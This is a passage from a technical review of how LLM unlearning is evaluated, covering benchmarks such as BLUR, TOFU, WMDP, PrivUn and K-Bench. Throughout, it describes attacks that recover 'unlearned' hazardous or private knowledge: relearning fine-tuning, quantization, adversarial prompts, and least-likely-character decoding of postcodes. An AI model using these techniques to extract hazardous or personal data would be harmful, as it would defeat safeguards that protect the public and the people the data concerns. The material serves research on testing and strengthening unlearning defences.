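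Relative to the original model, four of BLUR's five baselines did at least as well on combined questions as on retain questions alone, and the fifth, NPO with the KL penalty, did clearly worse. The comparison is imperfect because the original model's score of 1.00 comes from comparing its answer with itself. Still, much of the drop that BLUR reports on WMDP comes from the question format and the scoring. Nobody has measured how much they contribute to the drop on the other three datasets.

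An appendix to the BLUR paper has 50 harder questions comparing Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*. A language model judged the answers, and over 80% scored below 3 out of 5 for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. BLUR again gives no score for the original Llama 2, whose sample answer claims that the One Ring is not a physical object.

### Do simple methods do better?

Hu and colleagues report that simple approaches did better on average than more recent ones. On combined questions, the average over the four datasets is 0.18 for gradient ascent with the KL penalty and between 0.14 and 0.15 for the other four methods, so the claim depends mostly on one method. Gradient ascent with the KL penalty also forgot less than NPO, since its answers to forget questions overlapped with the original model's by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.22 for NPO. Plain gradient ascent tied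 with NPO on forgetting and led by only 0.01 on combined questions.

The choice of methods also matters. The baselines for combined questions didn't include RMU, which beat all five of them on WMDP in Ling and colleagues' results, with about as much forgetting as gradient ascent with the KL penalty.

Hu and colleagues suggest that scores fall because developers design modern methods for questions that belong cleanly to either the forget set or the retain set. If so, methods that train on a separate retain set might show the largest falls when questions mix the two. But adding the KL penalty, which uses retain text, made the proportional fall larger in some cases and smaller in others.

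The inserted terms test this explanation better because the original question stays intact. BLUR replaces wrong options in MMLU questions with terms from the forget set, so the options for a question on abstract algebra might include the name of a viral protein. On WMDP, RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, as Thaker and colleagues had found, while gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB stayed within two points of their original scores. The explanation therefore fits RMU, which reacts to hazardous vocabulary, much better than it fits the other methods.

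### Three grades of relearning text

BLUR grades relearning text by how closely its topic relates to the forgotten material. For Harry Potter, high-grade text is about the character, medium-grade text is about wizards and magic, and low-grade text is *Lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler. For RWKU's famous people, high-grade text is about films and celebrities, and medium-grade text is about car brands. The table gives overlap with the original model's answers to forget questions, so a higher number means more recovery.

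| Dataset and method | Before relearning | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
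| RWKU, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that closer text tends to recover more, and the Harry Potter and WMDP results fit this. They also write that even barely related text improved the score for every dataset and method, but on RWKU the filler text lowered it for all three methods. Text about car brands restored almost as much about famous people as text about celebrities did. Gradient ascent had the highest average overlap after relearning on the high-grade text, so simple methods had no advantage.

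The high-grade Harry Potter text is also flawed because it answers at least one of BLUR's questions. The text is the essay from the 2024 experiment, where this was harmless because the test was to continue passages from a novel. BLUR tests trivia, and one question asks for Harry's birthday, which the essay gives as July 31, 1980. Some of the large gain in those rows may therefore come from learning answers from the essay rather than recovering unlearned knowledge.

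BLUR has no relearning data for TOFU. Its makers thought it too hard to grade how closely a text relates to invented people.

### Sentence structure against topic

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) challenged BLUR's conclusion about topic in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They point out that BLUR trains for one pass over each text, so longer texts get more training steps. Scores also rise and fall during training. They gave every text the same number of steps, scored the model after each one and kept the best result. Medium-grade text then often did nearly as well as high-grade text, and on Harry Potter even *Lorem ipsum* came close. Keeping the best of many noisy scores makes weak attacks look somewhat stronger than they are, but it is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker could achieve.

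They proposed that what matters is similar sentence structure, and tested this on TOFU's 5% forget set with Llama 2. The target questions ask for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and birth date. They compared two relearning sets:

- The topical set has all the other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- The structural set asks for the full names of different authors, taken from the retain set, such as one born in Taipei.

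To measure structural similarity, they count the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer string

"Born in Kuwait" and "born in Taipei" are both 14 characters long and differ by 6 edits, so their similarity is 1 − 6/14 = 0.57. The structural set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, and the topical set 0.23. Two measures based on grammar instead of spelling gave the same ordering.

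The difference in recovery was large. The table gives the share of target questions for which the model produced the exact full name.

| Relearning steps | Topical set | Structural set |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

A retrained model stayed at 0% throughout with either set, so it did not learn the names from the structural set. Training on the structural set also recovered more than training on the topical set after NPO and SCRUB. In a separate comparison, models trained to refuse recovered faster than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO.

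The topical set's failure is surprising because the set contains the answers in reverse. It states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and the target question asks who was born there. A human reader could answer from the text, but neither the unlearned nor the retrained model did. This kind of control therefore shows what a model can learn from a text in a few steps, which may be less than the text contains.

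Yoon and colleagues explain the result by separating each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword (the name). During unlearning, the loss on the template rose faster than the loss on the keyword. When they put the template in the prompt, the model completed it with the forgotten name about 90% of the time. Because this test involves no training, it is direct evidence that the names were still in the model. Relearning on the structural set restores the template, and the model then supplies the name, much as it supplied "Mark" after "Anthony".

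### How far the finding extends

TOFU's name questions are unusually uniform, which favours an explanation based on structure, so Yoon and colleagues also tested ten Harry Potter questions that Llama 2 could answer from pretraining. Fine-tuning on BLUR's high-grade essay had little effect, although the essay fully or partly answers five of them. Fine-tuning on questions in the same form about other stories, such as one on Frodo Baggins's birthday, had a strong effect. But the scores sometimes exceeded those of the model before unlearning, which recovery alone can't explain. The fine-tuning may also have taught a model without chat training to answer questions better.

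A third experiment compared relearning data that resembled the unlearned text with data that resembled the test. The researchers ran gradient ascent on WMDP's biology papers and tested the model on five questions about a harmless review article. Relearning on the article's sentences, with the answers replaced by nonsense, restored much more than relearning on nonsense questions in the test's format. The structure of the unlearned text apparently matters more than that of the test, although the altered article also kept some of its original subject matter, including the name of an enzyme.

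Structure explains BLUR's own results less well. The three grades of Harry Potter text have similarities of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, which fits their similar effects in the rerun. On WMDP, however, similarity falls from 0.22 to 0.18 as the text becomes less related in topic, so either structure or topic could explain those results.

*Distance Is Not Enough* provides independent evidence from TOFU. Fine-tuning 1-billion-parameter unlearned models on the retain set alone, which covers other authors in the same question format, raised extraction strength on the 10% forget set from 0.03 to 0.39 for the model unlearned with gradient ascent and from 0.10 to 0.29 for the one unlearned with NPO. The retrained model stayed at 0.06. At 3 billion parameters, the NPO model rose only from 0.06 to 0.09. The gradient ascent model had lost all its utility before the attack and regained it during fine-tuning,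 so part of its rise in extraction strength may come from the model regaining its general abilities.

Yoon and colleagues propose syntactic diversification as a remedy. Before unlearning, GPT-4o rewrites the forget-set questions in varied forms but keeps the answers the same. For example, "What is the full name of the author born in..." might become a remark about a writer who "came into the world in Tel Aviv". The rewriting cut the questions' similarity to the structural relearning set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, relearning no longer restored the names, and entering the template no longer produced them. Average utility on retained authors rose from 0.16 without the rewriting to 0.31 with it, which is still poor.

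That test used the old structural set, which no longer resembles the rewritten questions. If relearning depends on similarity to the unlearned text, a harder test would use relearning questions as varied as the rewritten ones.

### Choosing the relearning data

A benchmark that varies only the topic of its relearning text can pass a method that other relearning text easily defeats. In the TOFU experiment, relearning on the topical set recovered none of the names, while relearning on questions about unrelated people recovered 80%. Relearning data should therefore vary topic and structure separately, and include text in the same form as the forget set. TOFU, which BLUR left out, suits this well because it has uniform questions and a retrained model to use as a control.

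Screening fine-tuning data by topic has the same weakness. A company that sells fine-tuning could block a customer's file about the forgotten authors, but would have little reason to block questions about other people.

The amount of training should be chosen as carefully as the text. In one comparison in *Distance Is Not Enough* that used forget and retain data together, raising the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.00001 increased RMU's extraction strength after the attack from 0.05 to 0.46, while a rate of 0.0001 damaged every model. A benchmark should give each text the same number of steps, try several learning rates and report the whole curve. It should also train a model that never learned the answers on every text. Someone should compare the text with the final test questions, which would have caught Harry's birthday.

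## Tests of private data, multi-step questions, agents and image models

The relearning attacks on TOFU and in BLUR end by asking the model about the forgotten material and scoring its reply. Several suites from 2026 test for this material elsewhere, such as in the answers a model ranks last, the text that passes between an agent and its tools, and replies to questions that use the forgotten fact only as an intermediate step.

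### Personal details from the Enron emails

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their main forget set from the Enron corpus, about 500,000 company emails that a US regulator made public. They paired people with personal details such as email addresses and wrote every question from one template, "Tell me the [type of detail] of [person]". Their target model is a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fine-tuned on this data and on MUSE's news articles, and their retrained model was fine-tuned only on the news articles.

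Developers can rarely find every copy of someone's data, so each of the 19 baseline methods receives only part of the forget set, usually 20% or 50%. The testers then ask the model about everyone, first directly, then with worked examples in the prompt, and finally after fine-tuning it on 50 examples. The table gives the percentage of details recovered when methods received 20% of the data. For the unlearned models, the figures cover the people in that 20%. The last column is a utility score on questions about the news.

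| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning epochs | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 | 3 | 27.4 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 3 | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 | 10 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 3 | 23.8 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 30.6 | 66.0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| "I don't know" | 16.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 | 3 | 29.0 |
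| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 10 | 8.4 |

DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal, appeared to work perfectly on direct questions, but a few examples in the prompt brought it back to the target model's level. NPO resisted the prompt examples but failed after fine-tuning, when it reached 56.8%. The retrained model reached only 13.1% after fine-tuning with the same number of examples and epochs, which is strong evidence that NPO's forgetting was shallow.

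Chen and colleagues also measure shallow forgetting by the gap between a model's score on direct questions and its score after fine-tuning, which exceeds 50 points for 15 of the 19 methods. But the gap is 46 points even for the target model, which had not been through unlearning, so much of the gain comes from teaching the model how to answer this kind of question. The comparison with the retrained model is more informative, but it isn't always fair. RMU was fine-tuned for ten epochs and the retrained model for three, so the five-point difference between them may reflect the extra training. RMU had also lost most of its ability to answer questions about the news.

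The control reveals a larger problem in a second experiment, on the older GPT-2-Large. After fine-tuning, the target model recovered 46.7% of the details, and the retrained model recovered 42.1% even though it had not trained on the emails. Perhaps many work addresses are easy to guess from a name once a model has seen a few. The two reference models' scores are too close for the test to confirm that shallow forgetting is universal, although Chen and colleagues interpret the results that way.

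Unlearning also affected people whose data the methods never received. After NPO and fine-tuning, recovery was 56.8% for the people whose data it had unlearned and 58.2% for the others. The effect did not follow the network of who emailed whom (a correlation of −0.05). With gradient ascent, it was strongest for people whose details produced training gradients similar to the forget set's (0.73). The shared template may explain some of this, since a method that suppresses one form of question suppresses it for everyone. Yoon and colleagues found on TOFU that unlearning lowered the probability of an answer's template more than the probability of the name inside it.

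PrivUn includes 424 TOFU questions about birth dates and birthplaces as a check on less uniform data. After gradient ascent, direct questions recovered nothing, while fine-tuning recovered 26% of the answers in the unlearned part. The retrained model reached 2%.

### Reading the least likely answer

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), Hu, Tian and colleagues (a different team from BLUR's) recovered data without fine-tuning. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They worded the question about each detail in four ways, which gives 6,400 question-answer pairs. The baselines are gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with the KL penalty, NPO, and preference optimization, which trains on substitute answers.

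The attacker is an auditor who has the unlearned model, knows which method produced it, and has the questions without the answers. Gradient ascent pushes the correct characters towards zero probability, so the auditor looks for them there. At each position, restricted inverse greedy decoding considers only a set C of plausible characters and picks the least likely:

next character = the c in C with the smallest P(c | question, characters so far)

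Suppose the forgotten postcode is A1N5W3. The unlearned model writes nonsense when asked for it, so the auditor instead compares the probabilities the model gives to letters and digits at the first position. If most have probabilities around one in a thousand and "A" has one in a billion, the auditor records "A" and moves on to the next character. This procedure recovered up to 97% of the postcodes from models unlearned with gradient ascent and the KL penalty. Guessing can't explain that result, because the format allows about 17.6 million combinations. Guessing would matter more for blood types, since there are only eight.

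Hu and colleagues score a model by its average error on the forgotten details before the audit (α) and after it (β). For postcodes, the error is the share of the six characters that are wrong. If a model's error falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the difference of 0.90 is the part of the leak that the audit exposed.

The result shows that the model leaks, but is weaker evidence that the original memory survived. Gradient ascent on a postcode would lower the probability of its characters even in a model that had never learned it, and the auditor could then recover the postcode in the same way. Running the same unlearning on a model never trained on the 400 people's data would show which explanation is right. The difference hardly matters to the person whose postcode is exposed, because the unlearning method has itself left a record of what it was supposed to delete.

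The audit also depends on knowing the format of the answer and which direction the method pushed it. Quantization, by contrast, recovered little. Hu and colleagues attribute this to private data being less entangled with other knowledge. Another possibility, based on Zhang and colleagues' account of rounding, is that unlearning had moved the weights far enough for the change to survive quantization.

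### Questions that need the fact as a step

A model may refuse to give a person's nationality but still give the continent their country is in. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote such multi-step questions using MQuAKE, a set of Wikidata facts, and the Harry Potter novels in MUSE. One question asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France.

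The questions follow six logical patterns, which require chaining two facts, applying a general rule to a case, recognizing someone referred to by another name, finding what two things have in common, eliminating alternatives, or reasoning backwards from a false consequence. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and other language models checked that each one breaks down into the intended facts and has a single answer. There are 500 questions per pattern for MQuAKE. For the novels, the paper gives 100 per pattern in its text but 50 in its table.

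Forget quality here is unrelated to TOFU's p-value. It is the proportional fall in accuracy:

forget quality = 1 − accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before

The table gives it in percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. PALU evens out the probabilities of the most likely tokens at the start of a sensitive answer, and attention shifting makes the model attend less to important words in the forget set.

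| Method | Single fact | Chain | Elimination | Reasoning backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

Multi-step tests usually use chains, and NPO and task vectors appeared to work much better on these than on elimination or backward reasoning. A negative score means that accuracy rose after unlearning.

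Some of the apparent leakage may come from logical deduction rather than memory. One sample question states that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that Entity X will not learn it, then asks what follows. A reader who has never heard of Dumbledore can answer that Entity X is not his student. Qian and colleagues have no retrained model, which would show how many such questions a model could answer without the forgotten facts.

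They then try to recover answers to the questions the model has stopped answering. One attack samples five answers and counts a success if any is right, another repeats the key words of the question, and the third rounds the weights to 4 bits. On Llama 3.1, rounding brought back 86% of single-fact answers after gradient ascent and 82% after NPO. Sampling five answers brought back 42% and 49%, respectively. None of these attacks could have taught the model the facts, although five tries at a question about continents will sometimes succeed by luck.

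Across three models, six methods and three attacks, multi-step questions had the higher recovery rate in 40 of 54 comparisons. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses the direct route to a fact but leaves deeper connections intact. The same pattern could also arise if the answers to multi-step questions are easier to guess, as a continent is easier to guess than a country.

The suite's robustness score is 1 minus the highest recovery rate. PALU did best on MQuAKE with Llama 3.1, at 0.87, but kept only half of the original model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The paper also reports a forget quality of 93% for PALU in that setting, which is hard to reconcile with the results by question type, where its best score on that model is 81%. The suite's main gap is that none of its attacks fine-tunes the model.

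### What an agent reveals besides its answer

An AI agent works in steps. It writes out some reasoning, calls a tool such as a database search, reads the result, and repeats until it gives a final answer. *K-Bench* reads six channels:

- the reasoning text
- the arguments the agent sends to its tools
- those arguments together with the results that come back
- the passages and document names returned by its search tool
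- the final answer
- a summary that the testers request afterwards

A query counts as a leak if the secret appears in any of them. The forget set is 1,000 of 5,000 invented people, each with a birth date, address, occupation and employer. Each experiment puts these details in just one place: the model's weights, the prompt, a collection of text passages, or a structured database. The table gives the percentage of queries that counted as leaks for an agent based on Llama 3.1, before any unlearning.

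| Where the secret is | Final answer only | All six channels | Main source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.2 | 68.2 | Summary |
| Prompt | 19.2 | 22.3 | Tool calls |
| Text passages | 20.3 | 60.2 | Tool results |
| Database | 83.2 | 85.5 | Tool results |

The reasoning text leaked nothing on this model but leaked heavily on six newer models that companies serve through an interface and that return their reasoning. When the prompt contained the secret, the secret appeared in those models' reasoning in 75% to 100% of queries.

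StaR, a method that filters the agent's reasoning, cut leaks through the final answer from 83.2% to 46.3% when the secret was in the database. The overall leak rate did not fall, because the tool results still contained the secret in 85.7% of queries. Whether this is a breach depends on who can read the tool results. A customer who sees only the final answer is less likely to see the secret, but anyone with access to the logs can still find it there.

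*K-Bench* criticises TOFU, MUSE and WMDP because a model can pass their tests while the agent leaks information from its prompt or documents. This is a fair warning against certifying a whole product with those tests, but it is less persuasive as a criticism of unlearning, since changing the weights cannot delete a database record, and the operator can delete it directly. When the secret was in the weights, the older kinds of test worked. A TOFU-style direct question recovered 78% of the details from Llama 3.1, more than the agent revealed through all six channels.

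Incomplete runs also explain part of the jump from 15.2% to 68.2% for secrets in the weights. The Llama agent failed to complete 45% of its runs properly, and the answer-only figure counts a missing answer as no leak. Mistral-7B provides more reliable evidence because its agent completed its runs even when the testers added random noise to its activations. For that model, reading the other channels raised the measured leak rate from 19.0% to 41.5%.

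The headline K-Score multiplies three numbers:

K-Score = (1 − leakage on the forget set) × (1 − change in leakage on the retain set) × (1 − increase in failed runs)

With leakage of 0.10, a change of 0.05 and 20% more failed runs, the score is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.68. Multiplying the three factors prevents a method from earning a high score by breaking the agent, which averaging them would allow.

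None of the twenty published weight-based methods demonstrably removed secrets from the weights. O3 (0.997) and ECO (0.906) scored highest in the main comparison on Llama 3.1. ECO corrupts questions about forgotten people. Thaker and colleagues had already bypassed this defence on TOFU. O3 switches off the added weights that hold the secret whenever a detector, assumed here to be perfect, recognises such a question. Both methods leave the secret stored. The K-Score therefore measures how well a method suppresses a secret when someone without access to the weights asks a fixed list of questions. *K-Bench* does not test methods against relearning, quantization or probing.

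### Models that read images and text

A model that processes pictures may stop naming a person in a photograph but still answer a written question about them. *Open-MMUnlearning* combines five existing benchmarks for such models and compares ten methods on one of them, MLLMU-Bench, with 10% of the data as the forget set. Its recovery tests fall into three groups: changes to the model (quantization, relearning or probing), changes to the input, and membership inference. The input changes include removing the picture, replacing it with another picture of the same subject, and presenting the request as an image.

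In the suite's relearning test, the retrained and unlearned models train with the same number of examples, number of steps and learning rate. The relearning text covers the forgotten subject but excludes the test questions. As in OpenUnlearning, the retrained model's gain measures how much the text itself teaches. Training the retrained model for longer would let it catch up with the unlearned one and hide the difference between them.

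A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but the model may still be unable to state it. *Open-MMUnlearning* therefore leaves probing out of its measure of recovered behaviour and out of the tests of metrics it adapts from OpenUnlearning. But it includes probing in the robustness score it uses to compare methods, where probing makes up a third of the result for changes to the model.

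That robustness score measures how poorly the model answers after each attack, regardless of how the retrained model answers, so it doesn't use the matched comparison. This affects the results, where higher scores are always better.

| Model | Overall | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.622 | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 |
| Retrained | 0.638 | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 |
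| Gradient ascent | 0.574 | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 |
| Gradient difference | 0.647 | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.647 | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 |

The target model was trained on the forget set and the retrained model was not, but their overall scores differ by only 0.016. Gradient difference and MIP-Editor, which edits selected paths through the network, rank above the retrained model. Gradient ascent has the highest robustness because the model it produces can barely answer anything.

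The suite's own tests suggest that weak metrics are a cause. The scores after quantization, relearning and probing combine fill-in-the-blank accuracy, classification accuracy and ROUGE. In separating models that had learned the facts from models that had not, fill-in-the-blank accuracy had an AUC of only 0.63 and classification accuracy only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.87 for ROUGE.

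### Which tests count towards the main score

The standard scores of TOFU, WMDP and MUSE don't include a relearning or quantization test. OpenUnlearning provides both but leaves them out of its ranking of methods. The newer suites give recovery tests more prominence, though the tests differ from suite to suite.

| Suite | Recovery tests in the main results or score | Separate or absent |
|---|---|---|
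| PrivUn | Examples in the prompt and fine-tuning, in separate columns | No quantization |
| Hu and colleagues | Decoding the least likely characters | Quantization is separate |
| Qian and colleagues | Resampling, repeated key words and quantization | No fine-tuning |
| *K-Bench* | Reading all six channels | Rephrasing is separate; no fine-tuning or quantization |
| *Open-MMUnlearning* | Quantization, relearning, probing, five changes to the input, and membership inference | A jailbreak that combines image and text is separate |

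*Open-MMUnlearning* has the longest list of robustness tests, but relearning counts for one twenty-seventh of the overall score. The benchmark averages the tests within each group, averages the groups into a robustness score, and then averages that with the scores for forgetting and utility. If a method's relearning score fell from 1 to 0, its overall score would drop by 0.037, which a developer could offset with a modest gain in utility.

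Qian and colleagues calculate robustness from only the most successful attack. NPO on Llama 3.1 scores 0.18 because rounding restored 82% of the single-fact answers. It would have scored 0.44 if they had averaged all its recovery rates.

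## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

A relearning attack that trains on the tested facts can't show by itself that the model had retained them after unlearning. If someone fine-tunes a model on the sentence "Marta Velin was born in Kotor" and then asks where Velin was born, even a model that had never seen the name should answer correctly. A high score after the attack could therefore come from knowledge that survived unlearning, from the attack's training, or from both.

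Quantization doesn't teach a model new facts, but fine-tuning can, so fine-tuning attacks need a control. One control is to apply the same fine-tuning to a model retrained without the forgotten data and compare the results. Another is to test only facts that the fine-tuning text neither states nor implies.

### The same fine-tuning for a retrained model

Whatever a retrained model gains during an attack must come from the attack. If the unlearned model gets to the same score much sooner, surviving knowledge is the most likely reason. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a measure of this kind called the Anamnesis Index:

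index = relearning time of the unlearned model / relearning time of the retrained model

Relearning time is the number of epochs a model must train on the forget set before its accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the original model's. The index is the unlearned model's relearning time divided by the retrained model's. If the unlearned model needs 3 epochs and the retrained model needs 12, the index is 0.25, which suggests that information remains. An index near 1 suggests effective unlearning. OpenUnlearning's relearning ratio is similar, but it fixes the amount of training and compares the models' gains.

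The comparison can reveal a difference even between models whose outputs match. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on two billion tokens, half of them from the forget set, and a second model without the forget set. They trained the first model to match the second one's output probabilities, then fine-tuned both on the forget set for 500 steps. The first model learned the forget set significantly faster. Both models received the same fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning alone can't explain the gap.

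An attack can also work without the forget set. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) unlearned particular images from image classifiers, which lowered accuracy on those images to around 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone brought that accuracy back to nearly 100% for many different unlearning methods, while a model retrained from scratch without the images stayed at 50%.

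Retrained models also differ from one another, so a single one is a weak standard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 14 methods to make small image classifiers forget the handwritten digit 3, and compared each result with five models retrained without that digit. Almost every method cut accuracy on the digit to 0.6% or less, even the trivial method of deleting the output for "3". They then trained a new output layer on each model's internal features. Models unlearned with gradient methods relearned the digit better than any of the retrained models did, while models edited to remove certain directions relearned it worse.

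Researchers usually don have a model retrained without the hazardous knowledge. The closest substitutes are the language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which never learned the material because the developers filtered it out of the pretraining data. Those models resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. This is evidence that the ten passages that restored an RMU-unlearned model's score on WMDP did not teach it the subject, although the models and attacks differ.

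### Testing facts that the attacker never saw

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that needs no retrained model. They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method has removed that fact, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

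I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning method, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another and split them at random into two groups, T and V. The developer unlearns both groups. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. If unlearning only trained the model not to output such facts, fine-tuning on T should also restore its answers on V.

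Suppose a model knows the birth years of ten unrelated people, and after unlearning it does no better than guessing on four-option questions about them. An attacker then trains it on the birth years of five of the people and asks about all ten.

| Model, after training on T | Correct on T | Correct on V |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Unlearned, years hidden | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Unlearned, years removed | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

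The scores on T are identical, which is the re-teaching objection in miniature. Only V separates the models. Guessing would give four or more correct answers out of five less than 2% of the time. Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy on V of the original model after the attack

Here the rate is 80% when the years are hidden. When they are gone, it is still 20%, because the model can guess.

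They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions.

| Set | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, in groups of subjects that share little | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 questions left after removing skill-based and similar ones | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for randomly generated names | Fine-tuning |

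The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on false statements built from the wrong answer options. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but ran the attack with multiple-choice questions, training on 628 and testing on another 157. They tried six learning rates and kept the best result. They tuned each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

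For the three sets of pretrained knowledge, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. That rate includes correct answers that guessing alone would give. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70% after the attack, which keeps about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing. Most of the knowledge was still there by either measure. The need to preserve utility did not seem to be what prevented removal. Deeb and Roger ran RMU on the Years questions so aggressively that retained accuracy fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered the dates.

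Random Birthdays was the exception. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and false statements had rates below 35%. As a control, Deeb and Roger ran the attack on a Llama 3 that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, the models unlearned with these two methods scored only slightly higher than the control after the attack, so the methods may have removed nearly all of the knowledge.

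The result depended on duplicate names in the data. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods. They suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are superficial and easy to reverse, which would mean that benchmarks like TOFU make unlearning look more durable than it is for pretrained knowledge. But one dataset is weak evidence, and Yoon and colleagues recovered most of the tested names on TOFU, where the facts were also taught by fine-tuning.

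Deeb and Roger also checked that their attack works when the knowledge is certainly present. They taught a model the birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers. They then froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays, so the layers that stored them could not change during unlearning. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack raised it to 83%.

The attack could still miss facts that a method hides one by one in separate parts of a network. It also needs independent facts, so it can't test whether a skill such as programming has been removed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reuses the attack and the Years questions to compare models that had nearly equal accuracy before the attack.

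### Information that the test itself supplies

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that facts about different people may not be independent. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about the other authors. This gain could not be recovered knowledge, because Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU and had no earlier training on these invented people.

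They attribute the gain to spurious correlations in TOFU. Some of it may also come from practice at multiple-choice questions. Either way, when an attack trains on some TOFU authors and tests on others, a gain on the held-out authors does not prove that the model had kept facts about them.

Prompts can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues had raised RMU's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 54% with 100 tokens of adversarial text. Feng and colleagues estimate how much those tokens could hold. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, and the model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens:

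needed: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

available: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The adversarial text could therefore contain the answers. In a follow-up experiment, they overfitted a small Llama model to the WMDP biology questions, then used seven of those questions to search for adversarial text that worked on the overfitted copy. Adding that text to the original model's prompts raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

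However, capacity is only an upper limit. The search in the original attack used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, and it had no access to the answers to the other 1,300 or so. The seven questions in the follow-up could hardly have supplied the rest either. The ordinary Llama had not been through unlearning and may have known more than its 39.9% score reflected. If so, the text helped it use what it knew. Repeating the search on the ordinary model would help separate the two explanations.

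The paper's evidence about answer formats is harder to dispute. Besides taking the most probable letter, as WMDP does, a tester can compare the probabilities of the full answer texts or let the model write freely. With the adversarial text, accuracy was 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write its answer. Fine-tuning likewise restored accuracy by letter but not by answer text, particularly for NPO. Fine-tuning also took fewer examples when their format matched the unlearning text, so an attacker who picks the wrong format may miss knowledge the model still has.

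The ranking of methods also changed with the format. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest string that would make a model give the right answer, and counted a success if the string was below a set length. When the model had to write the answer, RMU lowered the success rate on WMDP's biology questions, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. But both methods made answers harder to extract as measured by the median ratio of answer length to string length, which fell from 2.50 before unlearning to 1.25 after RMU and 1.58 after NPO.

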